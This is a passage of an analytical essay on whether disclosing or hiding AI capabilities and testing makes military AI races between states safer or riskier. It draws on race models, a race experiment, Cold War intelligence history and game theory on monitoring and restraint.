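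The article's evidence on decisiveness has a similar weakness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible. The United States increased its spending until the Manhattan Project had cost 0.4 per cent of national income by 1944, and later went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fears. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that rising decisiveness increased risk. But enmity also rose over those years, because the United States entered the war in December 1941, and the model predicts that greater enmity reduces safety too.

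### An experiment on falling behind

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in historical cases. The July 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on 338 people in 172 pairs, recruited online. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and paid more money immediately.

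Each game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a prize worth £2. Unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the game. A winner who had chosen unsafe development every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had registered a prediction that the 90 per cent group would be safer than the 60 per cent group, but it was not. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing how the first players behaved, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Players' willingness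 to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The rival's previous move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. This estimate comes from an exploratory analysis, and a different statistical model in the paper's supplement gives a weaker effect that narrowly misses the usual significance threshold.

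The evidence for the title's claim is fragile. After a round in which both players were safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version of the analysis, players who are ahead appear slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The paper also warns that these associations do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

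The experiment can't show whether knowing a rival's position makes people more careful. Every player saw the opponent's moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so there was no comparison group in which this information was hidden. The researchers varied only the personal loss from taking risks, which fell on the winner alone, whereas a disaster in the models hurts both sides.

The experiment also doesn't contradict the claim that a large gap makes a race safer. An unsafe move gained only half a step on a safe rival, so many players who were behind could hope to catch up, and the model predicts risk-taking between close rivals. Unsafe moves also earned more in every round and the loser faced no penalty, so a player with no hope of winning had no reason to be careful. Giving up would therefore have looked the same as playing recklessly.

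A useful follow-up experiment would show progress to some pairs and hide it from others, start a few players far behind, and make an accident harm both players. Until that is done, the two effects of public information remain predictions from a model.

### Attacking the leader

States in these models can only choose how carefully to race. A real state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive weapon might instead attack the rival's programme.

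Bas and Coe (2016) study a related danger in nuclear proliferation. In their model, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize it, a strong state receives an imperfect signal of how far a rival's weapons programme has progressed. The estimated time until the rival finishes predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. A state can therefore tolerate a programme for years, then attack when it learns the programme is nearly complete.

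In the race model, a leader that can see it is far ahead has room to be careful. But a laggard that sees the same lead may decide it has to act before the leader finishes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deliberately use the threat of such action, deterring any bid for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage it. This works only if rivals can see roughly how far each programme has got. If they overestimate a programme's progress, they may sabotage it when it was no threat.

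*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the later article, describes a model by Debs and Monteiro in which preventive war can happen only if the arming state has private information about its capabilities. If a rival could see that nothing threatening was under way, it would have no reason to attack on suspicion. Bas and Coe's result suggests hiding a programme that is close to success, while Debs and Monteiro's suggests openness about one that is not. But if a state is open only when its programme is far from success, rivals can infer that it is getting close when it stops sharing information.

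The risk also depends on what a state reveals. A rival can judge the gap from how well a system performs, but to carry out an attack it needs to know where the computers are, who supplies the electricity, or how the network is defended. A government with good reason to disclose performance may still refuse. Earlier research on arming and bargaining, which Emery-Xu and colleagues review, finds that states prefer to hide their capabilities because secrecy gets them better deals, even when it makes war more likely.

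### Is military AI a close race?

The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, where dropping every precaution is worth 1 unit of capability. Two states are "close" when the gap between their capabilities is small compared with what a state could gain by cutting safety.

Suppose that full safety work takes twelve months and that enmity is 0.5. If the higher score always wins, a leader chooses full safety once its lead is worth six months, so a rival eight months behind puts no pressure on it. If full safety work took three years, the leader would need a lead of eighteen months, and the same rival would be close enough to make it cut safety work. Applying the model to the United States and China therefore requires an estimate of how long full safety work takes, as well as how many months one country is behind the other.

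It is also hard to know which gap to measure. Public comparisons of American and Chinese AI mostly rank commercial models on shared test questions. These rankings give some indication of the technology available to each government, but not of whose drones can find a target through smoke and jamming, or how well an army has connected its software to its sensors and trained its officers to use it. A country could lead in language models and trail in autonomous boats, so outsiders can't infer the military gap from the commercial one. A single figure for "military AI" would also hide the differences between systems.

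Governments know more than outsiders do, but each still has to estimate the other's progress. The public-information case assumes that both sides know the gap exactly, which is probably not true of any current military competition. A disclosure would move states part of the way towards that case, but the model does not show whether the effect would be proportional to the information disclosed.

### Is it decisive?

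Most military uses of AI improve something that armed forces already do, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage, planning supply routes or finding weaknesses in a network. If one army gets a better version first, the other is usually worse off but not defeated. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that even bitter rivals racing to build a new fighter jet or tank would have little reason to cut many corners, because losing is only slightly worse than winning. In the model, this counts as low enmity, whatever the two governments think of each other.

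Low enmity can outweigh high decisiveness, because safety between equal rivals depends on the product of the two. A race to upgrade targeting software might have a decisiveness of 20, because both sides know how to do it and the better-funded team nearly always finishes first. If losing does little harm, so that enmity is 0.1, the product is 2, and both states choose full safety even though they know they are equally capable. At an enmity of 0.9, the same two states would choose a safety level of 0.11.

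For routine military software, the model gives little reason to fear that knowing a rival's capability will start a race to the bottom. Its numbers are invented, and real armies do sometimes rush routine equipment into service, but exact knowledge of the rival's software is probably not the main cause when they do.

In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". A government that believes this may treat each upgrade as part of a single larger contest and accept risks that the upgrade alone would not justify. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk in this way. They add that a state might cut back on safety merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

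Losing a race to build a single system that could decide a war, or disable an enemy's nuclear forces, could be almost as bad as a disaster, so enmity would be close to 1. Emery and colleagues suggest that AI progress is more decisive when it comes from adding computing power to known methods, because the state with more computers can expect to win. It is less decisive when nobody knows which algorithm will work.

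The damage could also come from more than one state. In the basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but two rival armies would probably both test and deploy their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser's safety counts too. Each state then benefits less from its own care, so both take less. With a μ of 1.44, an enmity of 0.9 and an *m* of 6, the risk with no information rises from 5 per cent to 48 per cent if both states' safety counts equally. At an enmity of 0.1 it stays at zero, so the risk again differs between routine software and a system that could decide a war.

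Decisiveness can also change during a race, as it seems to have done with the atomic bomb. Early on, when nobody knows what will work, publishing capabilities can keep states from racing against a rival they only imagine is ahead. Later, when the path is clear and the two leaders are close, publishing can make both cut back on safety. If a government then stops publishing, its rivals will still remember what they have learned, and they will notice that it has stopped.

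## What do states assume when a rival's testing is secret?

When a state hides how it tests its military AI, its rivals have to guess. Secret testing could be bad news for them in at least three ways, and cutting their own testing is a sensible response to only one. Much of the writing on the subject, however, predicts that rivals will assume bad news and respond by testing less.

### Which worst case?

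Suppose state B is building autonomous patrol boats and publishes nothing about how it tests them. State A may fear that B is skipping tests and will have boats at sea a year early. A's obvious response is to hurry too, probably by dropping some of its own trials.

A may instead fear that B has secretly run thousands of trials and that B's boats work far better than they seem to. In that case, A would be foolish to drop its own trials, because it would be sending untested boats against proven ones. It would do better to spend more on its own programme, including testing, or on defences against B's boats.

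Or A may fear that B's boats are unreliable and that one will mistakenly fire on a ship in disputed waters. In *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out that the country under fire might not know whether any human had intended the attack. A hotline, more distance between the fleets and patience after an incident would all help, but fielding A's own boats sooner would not. A might even want B to test more, though Horowitz and Scharre note that better-tested weapons would also be more effective against A in a war.

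A rival's secrecy is consistent with all three fears, so a government advised to assume the worst still doesn't know what to do. The argument that secrecy erodes testing depends on governments fearing that a rival will field its weapons first and believing that those rushed weapons will work well enough to matter.

### Why planners lean towards pessimism

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. If state A buys missiles purely for defence, state B cannot be sure what they are for. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies the idea to military AI. Scharre argues that spending on it was too low to count as an arms race, but that states could still frighten each other into bad decisions. Making a rival less secure is not always harmful, since it may deter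 an attack, but it becomes a problem when the rival reacts. In the First World War, Germany's interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of French work on poison gas, and both armies suffered more without either gaining much.

The security dilemma only partly describes testing. State A's tests make its boats more likely to win a war, which threatens B, but also less likely to start one by accident, which helps B. Haste is more alarming, because if A shortens its trials out of fear of B, B sees A's boats arriving early and shortens its own trials. Horowitz and Scharre warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy in which countries rush poorly tested systems into service because each fears the others will do so first.

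The consequences of mistakes also push planners towards pessimism, because underestimating an enemy may lose a war, while overestimating it usually wastes money. Suppose a planner thinks a rival has between 0 and 100 working boats, with every number equally likely, and that missing a boat does four times as much harm as imagining one. The best number to plan on is 80, because the 20 per cent chance that the true number is higher, multiplied by four, then balances the 80 per cent chance that it is lower.

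That is a reasonable way to decide how many defences to buy. It works less well for deciding how much to test, because overestimating a rival's haste can lead to accidents as well as waste. But armed forces are used to accidents. According to Scharre, accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the US forces. An organisation that accepts such losses as normal may worry more about falling behind than about a fault in its software.

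### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have another reason to expect silence to count against a state. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can prove how good their product is or keep quiet about it, but can't lie. They showed that buyers will treat a silent seller as having something to hide, so sellers end up revealing what they know.

The same argument can apply to testing. Suppose each state's testing has a quality grade from 0 to 100, all grades are equally common, and every state wants its rivals to think well of its testing. If no state published its grade, rivals would assume each state had the average grade of 50, so any state above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those states publish, the silent states average 25, so any of them above 25 would gain by publishing too. This continues until only the very worst testers are silent.

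Security risks stop this process early. An enemy can learn from a detailed test report when a weapon fails, so even a careful state may want to withhold it. Suppose publishing does harm equal to 20 points. A state with a grade of 40 would be left with 20 after publishing. If every state below 40 stays silent, silent states average 20, so the state at 40 gains nothing by publishing. A silent rival could have any grade from 0 to 40. If publishing does 50 or more points of harm, nobody publishes, and rivals learn nothing about a state's testing from its silence. They should then assume it has the average grade of 50, not zero.

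Routine secrecy also makes it harder to infer poor results from silence. The US military encourages other countries to carry out strict legal reviews of new weapons, but CNAS reports that it does not share its own reviews of particular weapons. Its silence about one missile therefore doesn't suggest that the missile did badly. Silence is stronger evidence when a state stops publishing results it would normally publish, or publishes results for some systems but not for others of the same kind.

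Grossman and Milgrom's argument also requires that states can prove what they disclose, which is hard to do for software. Any government can announce that it tests thoroughly. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, observes that lying is easier when a technology provides little evidence of planned wrongdoing. And the argument assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A state that wants to frighten its enemies may be happy for them to think its weapons are unpredictable.

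### How pessimism can change the choice

A simple invented game shows how a state that would prefer to test can end up cutting tests. States A and B each choose whether to test fully or cut their tests. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B tests | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts tests** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both test, neither state gains by cutting alone, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. If both cut, neither gains by testing alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

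Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B tests. Testing is worth 4*p* to A on average. Cutting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A should test if

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* ≥ 2/3.

Suppose B's testing is secret and A's analysts can only place *p* between 0.5 and 0.9. If A plans on the midpoint, 0.7, testing is worth 2.8 and cutting is worth 2.7, so A tests. If A plans on the lowest value, 0.5, testing is worth 2 and cutting is worth 2.5, so A cuts. If B reasons the same way, both states cut and get 2 each, although each thought there was at least an even chance that the other would test. They could have had 4 each if both had tested.

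Instead of planning on the lowest value, a cautious planner could try to keep the largest possible mistake small. If A cuts its tests and the true chance is 0.9, it gives up 0.7, because testing would have been worth 3.6 and cutting is worth 2.9. If A tests and the true chance is 0.5, it gives up 0.5. Under this rule, A would therefore test, even though the estimates are the same.

The result also depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for testing alone. If that payoff were 1, the threshold would drop to 1/2, and even the lowest estimate would be just high enough for A to test. If it were more than 2, A should test whatever B does. A government that expects a rival's hurried weapons to break down in combat is in roughly that position. In the game, secrecy leads a state to cut testing only when it is unsure whether its rival tests, plans on the low end of its estimate, and expects to suffer badly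 if it alone tests.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building these missiles much faster than the United States was. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) history by Bird and Bird, attributes this belief in a "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy, deceptive Soviet announcements, poor intelligence collection and biased analysis, as well as real Soviet success in tests.

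U.S. analysts could follow Soviet test launches but knew very little about missiles in service. According to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a declassified assessment from about 1960, an exhaustive search had not positively identified any operational ICBM unit or launch site apart from the test range. Analysts still believed the Soviets were mass-producing ICBMs, mainly because more than two years had passed since the first tests, most tests had gone well, and launches had become more frequent. They advised officials to assume "for planning purposes" that the missiles had entered service by 1 January 1960.

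The armed services and the CIA disagreed widely about the numbers. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a secret memorandum from May 1961, lists their 1960 forecasts. The September 1961 figures in the table below come from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Source and date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
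|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

In June 1961 the joint estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers, but by September new evidence had reduced it to between 10 and 25. Bird and Bird credit the breakthrough to photographs from U-2 spy planes and Corona satellites. The agencies now believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome early missiles and wait for a better model.

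The photographs lowered some estimates, but the figure for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of targets in Europe, stayed at about 250 to 300 launchers, and analysts became more confident in it. The photographs did not persuade the Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs and kept to a figure at least twice as high as everyone else's.

By then the mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead had affected policy. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Bird and Bird write that the missile gap had in fact favoured the United States all along.

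Disclosure theory would have suggested that the Soviet Union did not have a large missile force. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Americans to believe that his missile force was powerful, so he would have shown off a large one if doing so had no drawbacks. But the Soviets had a military reason to hide any missiles they had, because the launch sites had little protection against attack and stood in woods that screened them from view on the ground. The Soviets would have kept quiet whether their force was strong or weak, so analysts had to rely on their general ideas about Soviet planning.

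The missile gap is good evidence that planners assume threats when they lack information. It is weaker evidence about secret testing, because American analysts could observe Soviet missile tests but misjudged how many missiles the Soviets then built. Satellites would also reveal little about AI testing, much of which happens indoors.

### The weapons programme that had ended

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks and converted its laboratories to other uses. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that Soviet leaders instead approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty that bans such weapons. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and by 1990 Soviet scientists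 had tested 13 disease agents as weapons, along with ways of delivering them.

Many people inside the Soviet biological weapons programme heard that they were only keeping up with the Americans. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from its secret laboratories for a history of it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all the interviewees had to attend KGB briefings, which claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but military planners may have believed them.

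The United States was fairly open about closing its biological weapons programme. American and foreign reporters watched the destruction of the weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former weapons facilities but complained that it was superficial. The Soviets claimed that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of an old army laboratory could not disprove. The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention had provided for on-site inspection, but the Americans and Soviets removed that provision from the final text.

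American deception made the Soviet story more plausible. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that a secret offensive programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out about the deception until early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

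How much this deception mattered is uncertain. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests more cautiously that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He also noted that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but this is weak evidence because the decision was at least 14 years old by then.

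The Soviet programme also had powerful supporters who had their own reasons for backing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern biology. He reportedly said that the party's leaders would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though the remark may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, wanted to keep it and probably to enlarge it. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials could see reports showing that the Americans really had stopped, but may not have passed them on.

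The biological case therefore suggests that a pessimistic belief can persist despite considerable openness when influential people benefit from it and no inspection can rule it out. A general who wants to skip trials of an AI weapon could similarly justify doing so by claiming that a rival has already skipped them. The biological case is poor evidence that secrecy alone causes an arms build-up.

### Secrecy that caused no alarm

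Some secret programmes provoke no reaction because rivals do not know enough to react. South Africa's hidden bomb and the Soviet biological weapons programme were two examples. The Soviet programme's first defector, a laboratory director, reached Britain in 1989. The United States did not restart its own offensive biological programme during nearly two decades of Soviet violations.

According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close its biological weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Military AI is harder to hide. The United States and China each know that the other has a large programme and lack only the details, much like American analysts during the missile gap.

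Analysts can also guess too low. In March 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), American intelligence saw no sign that the Soviets were trying even to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. By October 1972, U.S. analysts estimated that the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, compared with 1,054 on the American side. Satellites had made launchers much easier to count, but could not show what Soviet leaders planned to build next. Worst-case thinking was present throughout this period but did not always prevail. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes how, for most of the 1960s, analysts tended to think the Soviets wanted supremacy in every kind of strategic weapon, while the board responsible for the national estimates doubted that they could realistically hope for it.

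### Do states reason this way about AI?

Scharre makes the fullest case that militaries might skip tests because of competition with a rival. He argues that they can usually manage the risks of new technology, but may accept more accidents to field AI before a competitor. His main example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift in its own downwash. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The example shows that a wealthy military can skip important tests of a machine that carries its own troops. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the example does not show that fear of a rival has the same effect.

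American officials hold pessimistic views of their rivals' testing. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by Congress, judged that Russia and China were likely to field AI systems that were less rigorously tested than comparable American ones. In the game, a low estimate of *p* like this would lead a state to cut its own tests. The commission instead recommended better American testing, and wanted the United States to emphasise that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident. This advice reflected more worry about unreliable weapons than about being second. Scharre notes that some senior defence leaders have drawn a different lesson, describing safety and ethics as a burden that America's adversaries do not carry.

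Some Chinese officers have also worried about accidents. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including some on military AI. CNAS reports that he modeled them on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet warships that met at sea. Such rules can help prevent misunderstandings between ships or drones, but would do little for a state that feared losing a race to deploy them.

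Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that psychology and the behaviour of organisations will affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself. He adds that a country confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. In terms of the game, that confidence raises the payoff from testing when the rival does not. Two countries equally suspicious of a rival could therefore make different choices about testing.

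There is very little direct evidence that secrecy about AI testing leads states to cut their own tests. Scharre and Horowitz reason mainly from other technologies, such as self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots, where competition to reach the market may have contributed to accidents. They do not identify an army that rushed an AI weapon into service because it distrusted a rival's testing. The experiment on AI races does not address the question, because its players never had to guess what a rival was doing. Government files that might settle the question for real programmes are secret.

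It is unclear what Chinese planners assume about American testing, but they have public evidence to draw on. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found in a study for Congress that the Pentagon's testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI systems were safe and performed well. More recently the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in remarks quoted by Lawfare that in military AI "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. A Chinese planner could conclude from these public sources alone that the Americans are cutting corners.

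## Can seeing a rival's testing support restraint?

Seeing how a rival tests can help a state keep up its own testing if the information is accurate and timely enough. Simple game theory leads to this conclusion, and two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh support it with one important exception. Both papers are about companies developing AI, so their findings may not apply directly to armies testing weapons.

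### A condition and a choice

A state can't change its capability quickly. If state A learns that state B's patrol boats are a year ahead, neither state can immediately remove that lead. A can only decide how to race from behind, and in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, that can mean taking more risks.

A state chooses whether to test each new system and software update. Because testing is a choice rather than a fixed condition, a rival can respond in kind. If B drops its sea trials, A can drop its own, and if B resumes them, A can too. Once B knows that A is watching and will respond, B has a new reason to test.

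In the last section's example, each state gets 4 if both test and 2 if both cut their tests. A state that cuts alone gets 3, and a state that tests alone gets 0. If B chooses first and A sees the choice, A does best by copying B. B therefore gets 4 by testing and 2 by cutting, so it tests.

Capability and testing are not entirely separate. A state that gets monthly figures on its rival's capability can work out how fast the rival is choosing to move. And a state without test ranges or trained testers can't start thorough trials immediately, however much it wants to.

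### How accurate must a report be?

In practice, A won't see B's trials directly. It will have a report from an inspector, a spy or B itself, and the report may be wrong.

Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B tests. A needs to be at least two-thirds sure before testing is worthwhile, so without more information it cuts. Now it gets a report that is right with probability *q*, whichever choice B made. If the report is favourable, the chance that B really tests is

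0.5*q* / [0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)] = *q*.

A therefore tests after a favourable report only if such reports are right at least two-thirds of the time. If they are less accurate, A cuts its tests whatever the report contains.

A more suspicious state needs a more accurate report. If A initially thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B tests, the report has to be right 86 per cent of the time. If A starts at 60 per cent, 57 per cent accuracy is enough.

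B's incentives also depend on the report's accuracy, *q*. Suppose A follows the report. If B tests, it gets 4*q* on average, because a false alarm leaves it testing alone and gaining nothing. If B cuts testing, it gets 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) on average, because the report sometimes misses the cut and A keeps testing. B does at least as well by testing if the report is right at least 60% of the time.

Inaccurate reports can also do harm where trust already exists. Suppose A is 70 per cent sure that B tests, so A would test without any report. A then receives a report that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the report is unfavourable, A's confidence falls to 37 per cent and A cuts its own tests. In 14 per cent of all cases, B has tested properly but A cuts its tests because the report is wrong. A still gains on average from the report, but a careful B would have been better off if A had never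 seen it.

### When cutting alone pays best

So far, neither state has wanted to cut its tests while the other was testing. Now suppose a state that cuts alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first to field its boats can seize a disputed strait. The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting its tests, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both tested than if both cut.

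Seeing the rival's tests once no longer supports restraint. Even if A knows for certain that B is testing, A gets 5 by cutting tests and 4 by testing.

If the states face the same choice repeatedly, each can promise to test until it discovers the other has cheated, and to cut from then on. Whether this works depends on how much a state values future payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.8, a payoff in the next round is worth 80 per cent of the same payoff now. Testing forever, at 4 per round, is then worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20.

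A cheat gets 5 per round until the other state responds, and 2 per round after that. If the response comes after *k* rounds, cheating is worth

(5 − 3 × 0.8*ᵏ*) / (1 − 0.8).

| Rounds before the other state responds | Value of cheating | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 20 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 20 |

Restraint holds if a state detects a rival's cheating within four rounds, but fails if detection takes five. Better information helps here, even if neither state's capability or goodwill changes, because it gives the cheating state less time to benefit.

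Detection can deter cheating without being certain. If a cheat has a one-in-eight chance of discovery in each round, cheating and testing have equal payoffs, so any higher chance deters cheating. At one in eight, a cheat would go undiscovered for eight rounds on average, twice the limit for a fixed delay. Early discovery hurts a cheat much more than late discovery, so the possibility of being caught early provides most of the deterrence. Inspections that could happen at any time can therefore deter more than those on a fixed date.

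Restraint depends as much on the states' patience as on how quickly they detect cuts in each other's testing. With a one-round delay, restraint holds if both states have discount factors of at least one-third, but with a four-round delay they need about 0.76. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) studies players who are unsure about each other's patience. A government that faces an election, or expects a war next year, may care little about later rounds. Even with perfect test reports, its rival might suspect this and cut testing first.

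### Mistakes in a long relationship

False alarms are more dangerous when states deal with each other repeatedly, because a single one can end their cooperation. If each state has a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation in every round, and any accusation ends cooperation for good, cooperation has a 36 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds.

A state that suspects a rival of skipping agreed tests can wait for more evidence before responding. Suppose two states agree to put each software update through full trials with a probability of one half. Three untested updates in a row might mean that a state is cheating, but this would happen by chance one time in eight. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of problem, in which players agree to act at random in certain proportions and see only each other's actions. The players use statistical tests that they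 can check after every round while keeping the overall chance of a false accusation low. The tests still catch any cheating that matters in a finite time on average, and cooperation survives if the players are patient enough. But waiting for evidence delays detection, so a state has to balance the risk of wrongly accusing a rival against the risk of responding too late.

It also helps if both states see the same evidence. If A cuts its tests because of secret intelligence, B sees its rival break a promise for no apparent reason. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains that when everyone sees the same signal, players can agree on when to punish and when to cooperate again, even if the signal is sometimes wrong.

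A useful testing record would show which state cut testing first. In *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), players keep meeting new partners and learn a little about what those partners did before. If they learn what both sides did in past encounters, cooperation can last only if the gain from cheating is less than half of the victim's loss. The example above meets this condition, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4. If they learn only how a partner treated people who were cooperating, cooperation can last however tempting cheating is. Two rival states are hardly strangers, but they have the same difficulty because a bare list of skipped trials doesn't distinguish a state that retaliated from the one that cut testing first.

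### When companies can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes technological progress and the risk of disaster, which the repeated game leaves out. Two companies advance a dangerous technology at the same fixed speed. Either can stop at any time but can't restart. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either company is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk depends on how far the leader has advanced.

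A company keeps going as long as the percentage rate at which its own progress increases its profits is higher than the disaster rate, the rate at which disaster might strike. Suppose its progress increases its profits by 40 per cent a year, and the disaster rate starts at 10 per cent a year and doubles annually. The two rates are equal after two years, so the company stops then.

If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past this threshold. A company whose rival stopped there would want to stop too. The rival knows this, so it can stop first without worrying that the other will carry on. Under some other profit formulas the companies may stop earlier, but the leader always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

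In the next version, news that a company has stopped takes a random time to reach its rival. During the delay, the company that stopped loses ground and still faces the risk of disaster from its rival's progress. If the average delay is too long (more than 15 units of time in the paper's illustration), stopping first isn't worthwhile, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium that is certain to end in disaster. Equilibria in which both companies stop still exist, but the companies may not settle on one.

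With faster detection, both companies eventually stop, but they overshoot the threshold because each wants the other to stop first. Faster detection reduces what a company gains by holding out. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if detection is fast enough, and competition and risk meet certain conditions late in the race, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

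### Why faster detection can make things worse

All this assumes that each company knows its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. To isolate the effect of trust, they make the technology so dangerous that two willing companies should stop immediately. They find three zones:

- With low trust, willing companies never stop in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
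- With intermediate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria.
- With high trust, willing companies may still race forever, but the chance has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust grows.

Detection speed moves the boundaries between these zones. The table shows what a company can expect if it believes there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas and illustrative settings, with current profits set to 1 per unit of time.

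| Average detection delay | Stop now, when a willing rival also stops now | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, waiting for proof is a bad idea because the company has to keep racing in great danger until it arrives. If both companies are willing to stop and each expects the other to stop now, both do.

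With a delay of 1, proof that a rival has stopped comes sooner, and waiting for it is better than stopping. But if both companies wait, neither provides any proof. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so they race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring has eliminated early stopping without leading to any other restraint.

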